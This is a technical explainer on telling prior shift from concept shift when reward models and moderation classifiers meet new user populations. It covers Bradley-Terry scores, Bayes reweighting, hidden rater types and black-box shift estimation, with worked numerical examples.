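# Telling prior shift from concept shift when reward models meet new populations

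## Reward models and the ways two populations can differ

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good or acceptable a reply is. It is trained on human judgements and used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method best known from ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step because people can't grade every reply that a training run produces.

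The people whose judgements trained a reward model are the source population, and the people it now serves are the target population. A model fitted to the judgements of paid annotators in one country may be used to score replies for nurses or schoolchildren in another, and its scores often match the new group's judgements less closely than the annotators'.

Suppose a reward model's agreement with people falls from 75% to 68% when it is used with a new population. The new population may bring a different mix of situations. If the model agrees with people on 80% of factual questions and 60% of moral disputes, then a mix of three factual questions to one dispute gives 75% agreement, and a mix of two to three gives 68%. This drop can occur even if both populations would judge every reply the same way. Alternatively, the new population may judge the same reply in the same situation differently.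 Both causes can produce the same drop, but they need very different remedies.

### From judgements to scores

Most reward models learn from pairwise data, which record which of two replies to the same prompt a person prefers. The formula that turns such choices into scores is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, who used it for "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each reply a gets a score r(a), and

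P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Developers usually fit the scores by attaching a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and reply. For every pair of replies, they compute the penalty −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

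The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. The formula also allows only one score per reply, whoever is judging. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object that this treats human preferences as homogeneous. They instead model a population as a mixture of types, each with its own reward function. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply a to reply b nine times in ten, and the other 40% prefer it only twice in ten. Overall, a wins 62% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about half a point. That near-indifference describes neither group, and a different mix of the same two groups would have produced a different score.

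Pointwise data record a verdict on one reply at a time, such as harmful or not. A pointwise classifier applies the sigmoid to a single score and treats the result as the probability of the verdict. A score of zero therefore has a fixed meaning, a probability of 50%, and a developer can set a threshold, such as blocking anything above 70%. The literature uses "pointwise" inconsistently. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to any model that can score one candidate alone, including models trained on pairs. For comparing populations, the form of the data matters more than the form of the output, because people's verdicts enter through the data.

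A language-model judge needs little or no special training. Somebody gives a general-purpose language model instructions, a question and one or two replies, and asks for a verdict. One widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces has the judge weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, then name a winner or declare a tie. *IRPM* (2026) notes that such judges are increasingly used, though Lambert reports that they tend to trail dedicated reward models on benchmarks for this task. A judge also has a source population, but it is less clearly defined. It consists of the people whose text and feedback shaped the underlying model, plus whoever wrote the instructions.

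### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an item, meaning a prompt with its reply or pair of replies, and let y be the verdict on it. A population then has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives how often each item turns up together with each verdict. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first line multiplies how often an item comes up, P(x), by how often people give it a certain verdict, P(y|x). The second multiplies how common the verdict is, P(y), by how often an item with that verdict is this particular item, P(x|y). Both lines are always true. The kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same when one population replaces another.

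In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog hasn't changed.

In prior shift, which many papers call label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The usual example is diagnosis in an epidemic. Far more patients have the disease in January than in August, but the disease produces the same symptoms.

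In concept shift, the link between items and verdicts changes. The textbook's example is that people in different parts of the United States use different names for the same soft drink. Formally, either P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, or P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same.

The definitions given here follow Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, but the names are older. "Covariate shift" was already about ten years old by then. Researchers had been using different names for one thing and one name for different things, so Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed a consistent set of definitions. They quote one definition of covariate shift, which one of their own co-authors had helped to write, under which P(y|x) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. They also chose "concept shift" over the more usual "concept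 drift" so that the terms would match.

Their definitions include a condition that later users often drop. They restrict covariate shift to cases where the item causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior shift to cases where the label causes the item, as when a disease causes symptoms. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the reasoning. There is no particular reason for a mechanism that turns causes into effects to change when the causes become more or less frequent. Somebody who means to write a 7 moves the pen the same way even in a month when 7s are rare. So P(image|digit) is stable, but P(digit|image), which a digit reader has to estimate, changes with how common each digit is.

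Causal direction is harder to determine with human feedback. A reply influences the rater's verdict, but the user's situation influences the prompt, so the class whose proportions shift may well be the situation rather than the verdict. Recommender systems have a similar ambiguity. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) classifies a change in the user base as covariate shift and a change in a given user's interests as concept shift, but either can change the click rate.

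The proportions and the link can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that case aside as rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". It is probably not rare when the two datasets come from different groups of people, since people in a new country are likely to ask new questions and hold some different opinions. But it is hard to solve as long as nobody has asked the new group for any judgements.

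### The trap in Bayes' rule

A change in P(y|x) does not by itself show that people's values have changed, because P(y|x) also changes under prior shift.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use pneumonia to illustrate prior shift. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If one patient in a thousand has pneumonia, 0.8% of those who cough have it. If one in twenty has pneumonia, that share rises to 30%, even though the cough rates among patients with and without pneumonia are the same as before.

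Here is the same thing with verdicts, using invented numbers. A moderation model takes only the text of a chat message as input, while the raters who labelled its training data saw the whole conversation. In the source population, the raters judged 1,000 of 10,000 messages harmful. The phrase "I'm going to kill you" appeared in 200 of the harmful messages, mostly as a real threat, and in 90 of the 9,000 acceptable ones, mostly as a joke between friends. The raters therefore judged 200 of the 290 messages containing the phrase harmful, or 69%. In the target population, the figure is 29%. The table gives two possible explanations for the difference.

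| Per 10,000 messages | Source | Target with fewer threats | Target with changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful | 1,000 | 200 | 884 |
| Containing the phrase | 290 | 138 | 290 |
| Containing the phrase and judged harmful | 200 | 40 | 84 |
| P(harmful given the phrase) | 69% | 29% | 29% |
| P(the phrase given harmful) | 20% | 20% | 9.5% |

In the middle column, the new community makes fewer threats and the raters apply the same standard as before. In the last column, the conversations are unchanged, but the new raters do not flag 116 messages that the old raters flagged. Someone who compares only the 69% with the 29% cannot tell these two cases apart and will probably report that the new community is more tolerant.

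The size of the change under prior shift follows from Bayes' rule, which says that P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y) in each population. Set the source and target versions of P(x|y) equal, solve for the target's P(y|x), and scale the results so that they add up to one. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, arrive at

P_target(y|x) = w(y) P_source(y|x) / [sum over all classes y′ of w(y′) P_source(y′|x)], where w(y) = P_target(y) / P_source(y).

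The importance weight of a class, w(y), is its target share divided by its source share. In the middle column it is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 for harmful messages and 0.98/0.90 = 1.09 for acceptable ones. With two classes, the formula multiplies the odds by the ratio of the weights, which is 0.18 here. The phrase had odds of 200 to 90, or 2.2, in favour of harmful. Multiplying by 0.18 gives 0.41, which is a probability of 29%. The formula multiplies the odds for every other message by the same 0.18.

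When an item fully determines its verdict, however, P(y|x) is 0 or 1, and no reweighting can change it. Dive into Deep Learning notes that covariate shift and prior shift can then hold at once. The problem in the example arises because the dataset kept less than the raters saw. Had it kept whole conversations as x, the middle column would have shown only covariate shift, with fewer threatening conversations and the same verdict on each. So a change in P(y|x) is evidence of changed values to the extent that x contains everything the raters based their verdicts on, and in logged feedback it often doesn't.

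### Recalibrating and retraining

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the messages it rates 70% likely to be harmful, for example, people should judge about 70% harmful. Calibration also applies to pairs, where the probability is the sigmoid of the score difference. It is separate from accuracy, since doubling every score in a Bradley-Terry model leaves the winner of every pair unchanged but turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking both on held-out comparisons, along with the behaviour that the reward model leads to.

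Recalibrating means adjusting the model's output probabilities or threshold, for example by multiplying all the odds by 0.18, without changing what the model has learned about items. Retraining means refitting all or part of the model on judgements from the target population. For a two-way verdict, this kind of recalibration keeps all items in the same order. It therefore can't produce the right ranking if the target population considers joking threats fine and mild insults unforgivable, while the original population thought the opposite.

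Prior shift is easier to correct than concept shift, and the correction often needs no new labels. If harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before, the classifier's error rates on each class stay the same. Lipton and colleagues use this to estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled target items, and those proportions give the weights. This depends on the messages in each class not having changed, and they state that the task is impossible without some assumption about what the two populations share.

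No such shortcut exists when values change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the inputs are distributed exactly as before and every label has flipped. The unlabelled data look the same as if nothing had changed, so someone has to ask the new people for their preferences. This is true even of methods designed to avoid retraining. Sun and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged, but they still need a few of a new person's choices to supply as examples along with the question. They also prove that the simple transformer they analyse will mispredict some new people's preferences, however many examples it gets, if the examples show only which option the person chose. They add response times to fix this.

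Mistaking either kind of shift for the other can make the model underrate harmful content. In the last column of the table, the new raters changed their minds about one phrase. If a developer reads this as prior shift and multiplies all the odds by 0.18, a slur that the model had rated 90% harmful drops to 62% and passes under a 70% threshold, although the new community objects to it as much as the old one did. In the middle column, a developer who mistakes prior shift for concept shift pays for thousands of labels and retrains the model to match a tolerance that nobody has. The retrained model would fit the target data well enough for a while, but it would underrate the threats when they came back.

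## Choosing what counts as a situation and what counts as a judgement

Prior shift and concept shift can be defined for any x and y, and the diagnosis depends on which ones the developer chooses. The same log of conversations can show pure prior shift when the class is "moral dispute" and something much messier when the class is "reply that the user liked". The developer therefore has to choose the variables before estimating anything. Some choices, including the most natural one for pairwise data, make it impossible to tell the two kinds of shift apart.

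### What the model's own scores can show

Scores are the easiest thing to compare because they need no human labels. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector that flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. The detector is the same, so the X-rays must have changed.

Likewise, a reward model whose input doesn't include who is asking or judging gives an item the same score in both populations. The share of items that score above a threshold t is the sum of P(x) over all items with r(x) > t, and only P(x) can differ between populations. If the average score falls from 1.2 to 0.7, the new people are sending different prompts or the language model is writing different replies. The score isn't calculated from people's values, so a difference in values can't explain the fall.

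The new raters stopped flagging 116 messages as harmful. The messages hadn't changed, so the model gave them the same scores as before. Someone watching only the scores would conclude that nothing was wrong, because a change in values shows up only in people's judgements.

The model has to stay fixed, which is easy to get wrong with a language-model judge. The same reply can get a different score if somebody adds "the user is a nurse in Manila" to the instructions or the provider updates the underlying model. A judge that samples its verdicts at random is fine as long as its settings stay the same. A prompt whose dialect reveals the user's group is also fine, because a prompt in another dialect is a different input.

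Different inputs aren't necessarily prior shift, though. The new people might bring just as many moral disputes but word them differently, and their values may have changed as well. A difference in scores shows only that something besides values changed. Equal score distributions show even less, since a model can give the same scores to very different items.

### Why the winner of a pair can't be the class

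Suppose the class is which of two replies won, and the interface shows them in random order. If people prefer reply a to reply b with probability p, the left-hand reply wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p. (A bias toward the left side would change this, but that bias isn't the preference being measured.) Every population then has the same class proportions, so both importance weights are 1 and a method for estimating prior shift will detect none. Datasets that store each pair as "chosen" and "rejected" have the same problem, because the first reply wins every time in every population.

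*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) separates how often each prompt and pair of replies comes up from the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b, given the prompt and the pair. That probability is the fraction of comparisons between a and b on that prompt that a wins. A change in how often pairs come up is covariate shift, and a change in the preference probabilities is concept shift. Defining prior shift in this scheme requires another variable.

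Pairwise data also lack any information about how good the replies to a prompt are overall. Adding ten to every score changes nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the freedom goes further than that, because each prompt can have its own constant:

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b), where c may be any function of the prompt.

Comparing two replies to the same prompt gives information only about the difference between their scores. Someone could add ten to the scores of all replies to factual questions, subtract three from those to moral disputes, and fit the pairwise data exactly as well. A lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training language models on preferences without a separate reward model, extends this result from pairs to rankings of any length.

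A drop in the average score after the mix of situations changes is evidence of different inputs, but it doesn't mean that the new users get worse replies. The cancelling term also hides one kind of change in values. Suppose a population thinks no chatbot should answer questions about medication doses. These people may well pick the same answer as everybody else when asked which of two is better, because their objection applies equally to both. The objection would show up only if someone asked them to judge a single answer on its own.

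The prompt term matters when replies to different prompts are ranked together. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four replies each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six reward models each pick the best 30% of all the replies. The chosen replies had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's mean score on other replies to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but the average rating of the chosen replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt term evidently carried information about helpfulness, even in the three models trained on pairs, whose training data didn't determine it. In those models the term was right by luck or by carry-over from the underlying language model, and pairwise labels from a new population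 wouldn't show whether it had gone wrong there.

This leaves two workable choices. The verdict can be pointwise, or the class can be the situation. With s for the situation, the distribution splits into three factors:

P(s, x, y) = P(s) P(x|s) P(y|x, s)

A new population can differ in how often people bring each situation, which prompts and replies come up within it, and how people judge them. In the example where agreement fell from 75% to 68%, only the first of these, P(s), changed. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a similar split, with groups of people in place of situations, to make preference training more robust.

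Labellers should assign situations from the prompt alone, before seeing any verdicts. If they label a conversation "contentious" because raters disagreed about it, a change in values will move conversations between classes and look like a change in class proportions. A broad class can also contain different kinds of prompts in different populations. "Moral dispute" could cover euthanasia in one population and parking spaces in the other, in which case P(x|s) has changed. Splitting the class would fix this, but splitting too finely turns every covariate shift into a prior shift and leaves too few examples per class to estimate anything.

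### Which way the causes run

Schölkopf and colleagues' point about stable mechanisms favours prior shift when the class is the situation. A crisis leads a person to write a certain kind of message, so a population with more crises sends more messages of that kind.

A verdict on a reply is different, because a rater reads the text first and then judges it. The text is the cause, and the mechanism is P(verdict|text). If the new people judge as the old ones did, the result is covariate shift, and if they don't, it's concept shift. Prior shift with the verdict as the class would need P(text|verdict) to stay the same, and there is usually no reason why it should. Here is an invented case in which nobody's values change:

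| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts about a personal crisis | 10% | 40% |
| Share of prompts about recipes | 90% | 60% |
| Crisis replies that raters call harmful | 30% | 30% |
| Recipe replies that raters call harmful | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that raters call harmful | 7.5% | 15% |
| Crisis replies as a share of harmful ones | 40% | 80% |

The share of harmful verdicts has doubled, and the mix of harmful replies has changed too, with 80% of them now concerning a crisis. The doubling is therefore not prior shift in the verdict, although it resembles it. Applying the prior-shift formula anyway would multiply the odds of "harmful" by 2.2 for every reply, moving the typical crisis reply from 30% to 48% and the typical recipe reply from 5% to 10%. Both original figures were still correct. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) proves, for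 a broader setting that includes this case, that if only the shares of an observed feature change, the correct probabilities for each item stay the same. Average agreement may fall, but the probabilities don't need recalibrating.

In some datasets, verdicts do behave like diseases, in that what they describe comes before the text. In the moderation example, "harmful" mostly meant that the writer was making a real threat, and the intention to threaten came before the message. A rough test is whether the question had an answer before anyone wrote the text. "Is this person in danger?" passes this test, but "Is this reply patronising?" fails because it is about the text itself.

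Logging can also produce prior shift in verdicts. Suppose 10% of replies annoy people in two apps. In one, annoyed users click a feedback button 6% of the time and contented users 2% of the time, so a quarter of the logged verdicts are negative. In the other, all users click at the same rate, so a tenth of the logged verdicts are negative. If clicking depends only on the verdict, the annoying replies in both logs are alike, and the prior-shift formula is the right one. Lipton and colleagues note the parallel with choice-based sampling in econometrics, where people enter a dataset because of the choice they made.

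Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model may need adapting even when P(y|x) is the same in both populations, because training on limited data favours simple rules that fit the common inputs. A reward model that saw few moral disputes in training may be bad at judging them, so if it disagrees with the new population about disputes, it might have disagreed with the old one too. Showing that values have changed therefore requires comparing the two populations' own judgements on the same items.

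### Hidden types of rater

Let u be a rater's type in a population that mixes several. The probability of a verdict is then the sum, over types, of the probability that the rater belongs to the type and gives that verdict:

P(y|x) = sum over u of P(u|x) P(y|x, u)

If a company assigns items to raters at random, P(u|x) is type u's share of the population. The two types from earlier together preferred reply a to reply b 62% of the time, but the target population prefers a only 41% of the time. The table shows two ways this drop could arise.

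| | Source | Target with new shares | Target with changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of type 1 | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Type 1 prefers a | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Type 2 prefers a | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone together prefers a | 62% | 41% | 41% |
| Two different people disagree | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| One person, asked twice, gives different answers | 24% | 28% | 43% |

If rater types weren't recorded, both target columns show the majority switching sides on the same two replies, which is concept shift by definition. Recording types reveals that in the middle column each type judges as before and only the shares have changed. This is prior shift with the rater's type as the class. The importance weights are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so reweighting the old judgements gives 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.9) + 1.75 × (0.4 × 0.2) = 41% without collecting new ones. In the last column, reweighting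 by type isn't justified, and someone has to collect new judgements.

In ordinary speech, a population whose majority has switched from a to b has changed its values, so calling this a change in the shares of types may be only a matter of words. With one type for every possible pattern of verdicts, any change can be described as a change in shares. The type explanation is useful only if there are few types and the source data already contain all of them, because it then makes predictions about other items that can turn out to be wrong.

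Things are more complicated when users judge their own conversations, because different types then bring different items. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, call a change in the shares of unobserved groups a latent subgroup shift, and derive

P_target(y|x) ∝ sum over u of P_source(y|x, u) P_source(u|x) w(u), where w(u) = P_target(u) / P_source(u).

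The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to one. Suppose type 1 wrote 90% of the prompts of a certain kind in the source population. Reweighting type 1 by 0.5 and type 2 by 1.75 lowers that share to 72%, so a's winning share for these prompts falls from 83% to 70%, a smaller drop than the one from 62% to 41%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that correcting for covariate shift or for prior shift in the verdict generally leaves an error here that more data can't remove. The first correction assumes that P(y|x) stays the same and the second assumes that P(x|y) does, but both change when the types differ in what they write and how they judge.

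#### What pooled training does with the types

Most reward models learn from pooled, anonymous judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the model's input, including the rater's type. It proves that scores learned from such pooled judgements rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each reply by its average probability of beating the other candidate replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

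Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is a small nuisance to most of them and extremely useful to the rest. If 80% of users would rather not see it, replies without it win 80% of comparisons, however much the other users would lose. If the chatbot is then used at a school where most students are poor, both types of student still want what they wanted before, but the reward model ranks the replies the wrong way round for the school.

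A tiny change in the shares of different types of people can change which reply a reward model scores highest, even though the population's preferences barely change. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three types of people in almost equal shares and three replies that beat one another in a circle, each by about two to one. A reward model gives reply 1 the top score if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of people, and reply 2 if it makes up slightly more.

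The scores can change even when the types of people and their shares stay the same, because a reply's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with two equally common types and three replies. When the third reply makes up 2% of the alternatives that people see, reply 2 ranks above reply 1, and when it makes up 4%, the order reverses. Moderately changing how often each answer served as the alternative produced a similar reversal with real opinions, from a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars. Training one reward model per population and comparing their rankings is therefore a poor test for changed values, since the rankings may differ only because different language models wrote the replies.

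*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Borda count also tends to favour compromise, so a reply to which no group strongly objects can beat one with more enthusiastic but narrower support. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of person loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. The medium summary narrowly wins, with 50.3% of comparisons against either rival. If the new population consists almost entirely of people who love long summaries, they will find the model's preference for medium ones odd, even though the training data included plenty of people like them.

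#### Finding out about types

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of one number, and measuring how much of the total variation the replies themselves explain. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, even though the model had no data on which rater was judging what. This version of the method assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and it can't identify the types of rater.

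Without some such assumption, anonymous choices between two replies reveal very little about types. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that, for any one pair, they determine only the average preference. A 50–50 result is compatible with a population split into two firm camps, with one in which everybody answers at random, and with one in which everybody would have declined to choose if the interface had let them. Asking the same person twice helps. Code the two answers as +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance between types in their average answer. Then

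(rate at which two different people disagree) − (rate at which one person gives different answers) = τ/2.

In the middle column of the table this gap is 48% − 28% = 20 percentage points, so differences between types account for roughly two fifths of the disagreement and people's own inconsistency accounts for the rest. In the last column it is 48% − 43%, or about 6 points before rounding, because type 1 has become nearly indifferent. Repeating questions therefore makes it possible to distinguish two explanations that are both consistent with the pooled 41%. The theorem assumes that the second answer is independent of the first given the rater's type, and people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

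A proxy can reveal each type's share of the raters. A proxy is a recorded variable that depends on a rater's type but, once the type is known, carries no further information about the items or verdicts. Suppose 80% of type 1 raters and 30% of type 2 raters live in cities. If 45% of the target raters live in cities, then 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.45, so type 1's share s is 30%. Datasets such as PRISM, which link ratings to rater profiles, contain many possible proxies.

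That calculation requires knowing in advance how types and cities go together. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show how to avoid this requirement. From the source population they need the items, the verdicts, a proxy, and a "concept", meaning a summary through which the item affects the verdict within each type. In a hospital this could be a physician's notes on a patient's raw test results, and for a reward model it might be a checklist of what a reply contains. They compare how items and proxies vary together when the concept is fixed with how they vary together when the verdict is fixed too. The difference separates the types but doesn't name them. They then calculate each type's share of the target population from unlabelled target items, using the same kind of linear equations that Lipton and colleagues use for classes.

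The method has demanding conditions. The items and the proxy must each have at least as many categories as there are types, and the types must give different verdicts for the same concept. Target items are informative only if different types bring different items, so a company that gives all its raters the same replies needs the proxy for the target raters too. The relation between proxy and type must also hold in the new place, but living in a city may not go with the same opinions in Lagos as in Ohio. Most importantly, the method assumes that every type judges as it did before, so it can't detect changed values.

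### When kinds of shift mix

Some recent models allow more than a single change in proportions. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk propose conditional probability shift, in which the rate of a class changes differently for different values of an observed feature z, while the other features keep the same distribution among items with the same class and z. In their example, a disease affects 40% of older and 20% of younger patients in the source population, and 50% and 10% in the target. With equally many older and younger patients, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so correcting only for ordinary prior shift changes nothing.

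The correction applies the prior-shift formula with a separate set of weights for each z. If the source model gives a patient a 60% chance of having the disease, the corrected figure is 69% for an older patient and 40% for a younger one. In experiments on a hospital database, it beat prior-shift methods on balanced accuracy, especially when the overall rate hadn't changed.

For feedback, z could be the situation and y a pointwise verdict. Real threats might become more common in family disputes and rarer in gaming chats, and a moderation model would then need to raise its odds of a threat in family disputes and lower them in gaming chats. This is prior shift within each situation, although the name sounds like concept shift. The causal worry applies here too. If the verdict is a matter of taste, a population with different tastes will probably object to different replies within each situation,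 and the condition fails.

Factorizable joint shift lets the items and the verdicts change together, in a restricted way:

P_target(x, y) = h(x) g(y) P_source(x, y)

Here h depends only on the item and g only on the verdict. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends the theory from classes to verdicts of any kind, including numerical ratings. Any factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a prior shift and a covariate shift applied one after the other, in either order. Setting h to 1 leaves pure prior shift, and setting g to 1 leaves pure covariate shift.

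With two possible verdicts, the restriction is that the odds of "harmful" change by the same factor, g(harmful)/g(acceptable), for every item, because h(x) cancels when the formula for "harmful" is divided by the formula for "acceptable". This fails if the new raters object less than the old ones to one particular phrase, and it usually fails if the shares of rater types change. If the two types above gave pointwise verdicts, the odds on the reply that divides them would fall to 0.43 times their old value, while the odds on a reply that both accept 90% of the time would stay the same.

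Even with this restriction, unlabelled items can't settle the matter, as Tasche points out. Pick any positive g you like and set

h(x) = P_target(x) / [sum over y of g(y) P_source(x, y)].

The result reproduces the target items exactly. One choice of g leaves every verdict unchanged, another doubles the odds of "harmful" for every message, and both predict the same unlabelled messages. Choosing between them requires either some verdicts from the new population or a further assumption, such as h = 1.

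## Estimating the new proportions without new labels

When h is 1, only prior shift remains, and the unlabelled items usually contain enough information to estimate the new class proportions. Every method below assumes that h is 1. Their other requirements differ, mainly in how reliable the classifier's probabilities must be.

Suppose a harm classifier either flags or passes each message. On labelled source messages held out of training, it flags 80% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the acceptable ones (its specificity). The source raters judged 20% of messages harmful, so the classifier flags 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 24% of source messages. It flags 38% of messages in the target population, where none have been labelled.

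As the share of harmful messages rises, the classifier produces more misses and fewer false alarms, so the error in its flag rate depends on the share being estimated. The target's 38% flag rate therefore can't be corrected to 34% by subtracting the four points by which the source flag rate was too high.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues named their solution black-box shift estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Under prior shift its error rates on each class stay the same, so it still flags 80% of the harmful messages and 10% of the acceptable ones. Writing ŷ for the output and y for the true class,

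P_target(ŷ) = sum over y of P_source(ŷ|y) P_target(y) = sum over y of P_source(ŷ, y) w(y).

The last step multiplies and divides by P_source(y), which turns the target shares into importance weights. The numbers P_source(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix, a table of how often each output occurs together with each true class:

| Share of all source messages | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.16 | 0.08 |
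| Not flagged | 0.04 | 0.72 |

Each row gives one equation:

0.16 w(harmful) + 0.08 w(acceptable) = 0.38

0.04 w(harmful) + 0.72 w(acceptable) = 0.62

The solution is w(harmful) = 2 and w(acceptable) = 0.75. Harmful messages are twice as common as before, so their estimated share is 2 × 20% = 40%.

With k classes there are k equations. If C is the confusion matrix and μ lists the output rates in the target, then Cw = μ, so w = C⁻¹μ. To estimate the proportions of different situations, a developer would train a classifier to sort prompts into categories such as factual questions and moral disputes, then use its confusion matrix in the same way.

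Besides prior shift, BBSE requires every class in the target to occur in the source, because reweighting can't change a share of zero. The matrix must also be invertible, which fails if the classifier can't tell some classes apart. For example, a classifier that flags 30% of harmful messages and 30% of acceptable ones will flag 30% of any mixture, so its flag rate can't be used to estimate the proportions. The classifier can otherwise be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, because the matrix includes its error rates and the equations correct for them.

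With two classes there is a shortcut. If θ is the target's share of harmful messages, the flag rate is 0.8θ + 0.1(1 − θ), so θ = (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.40. In general,

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is the two-class case of BBSE. Lipton and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of their estimator since 1966.

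The formula can give impossible answers. A flag rate of 8% would put the share of harmful messages at −3%. Either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the classifier's error rates have changed. Replacing the −3% with zero hides the problem without identifying the cause.

### Sampling error and the smallest singular value

Nobody knows C or μ exactly. Suppose a developer has n labelled source items and m unlabelled target items. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

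‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where ŵ is the estimate, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, c is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of C. (They call σ an eigenvalue, but their proof needs the singular value.) The error falls as either sample grows, and it is larger when the populations differ more, because ‖w‖² is then larger.

A change of size d in the weights can change the output rates by as little as σd, where σ is the smallest singular value. BBSE calculates the weights from the rates, so it can magnify an error in the rates by up to 1/σ. In the example, σ is 0.154, so an error of 0.01 in the rates can become an error of 0.065 in the weights. A classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 60% would have a σ of 0.054, which makes 1/σ² about eight times larger. Even a perfect classifier would only raise σ to 0.20, the source share of the rarer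 class, so weights for rare classes are hard to estimate however good the classifier is.

The theorem isn't meant for calculating error bars. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², which here means about 35,000 labelled messages. For two classes, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more practical approximation:

variance of θ ≈ [ p(1 − p)/m + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/n₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

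Here p is the target flag rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled harmful and acceptable messages. With 200 harmful and 800 acceptable source messages and 2,000 target messages, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 45%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the interval would run from about 20% to 60%.

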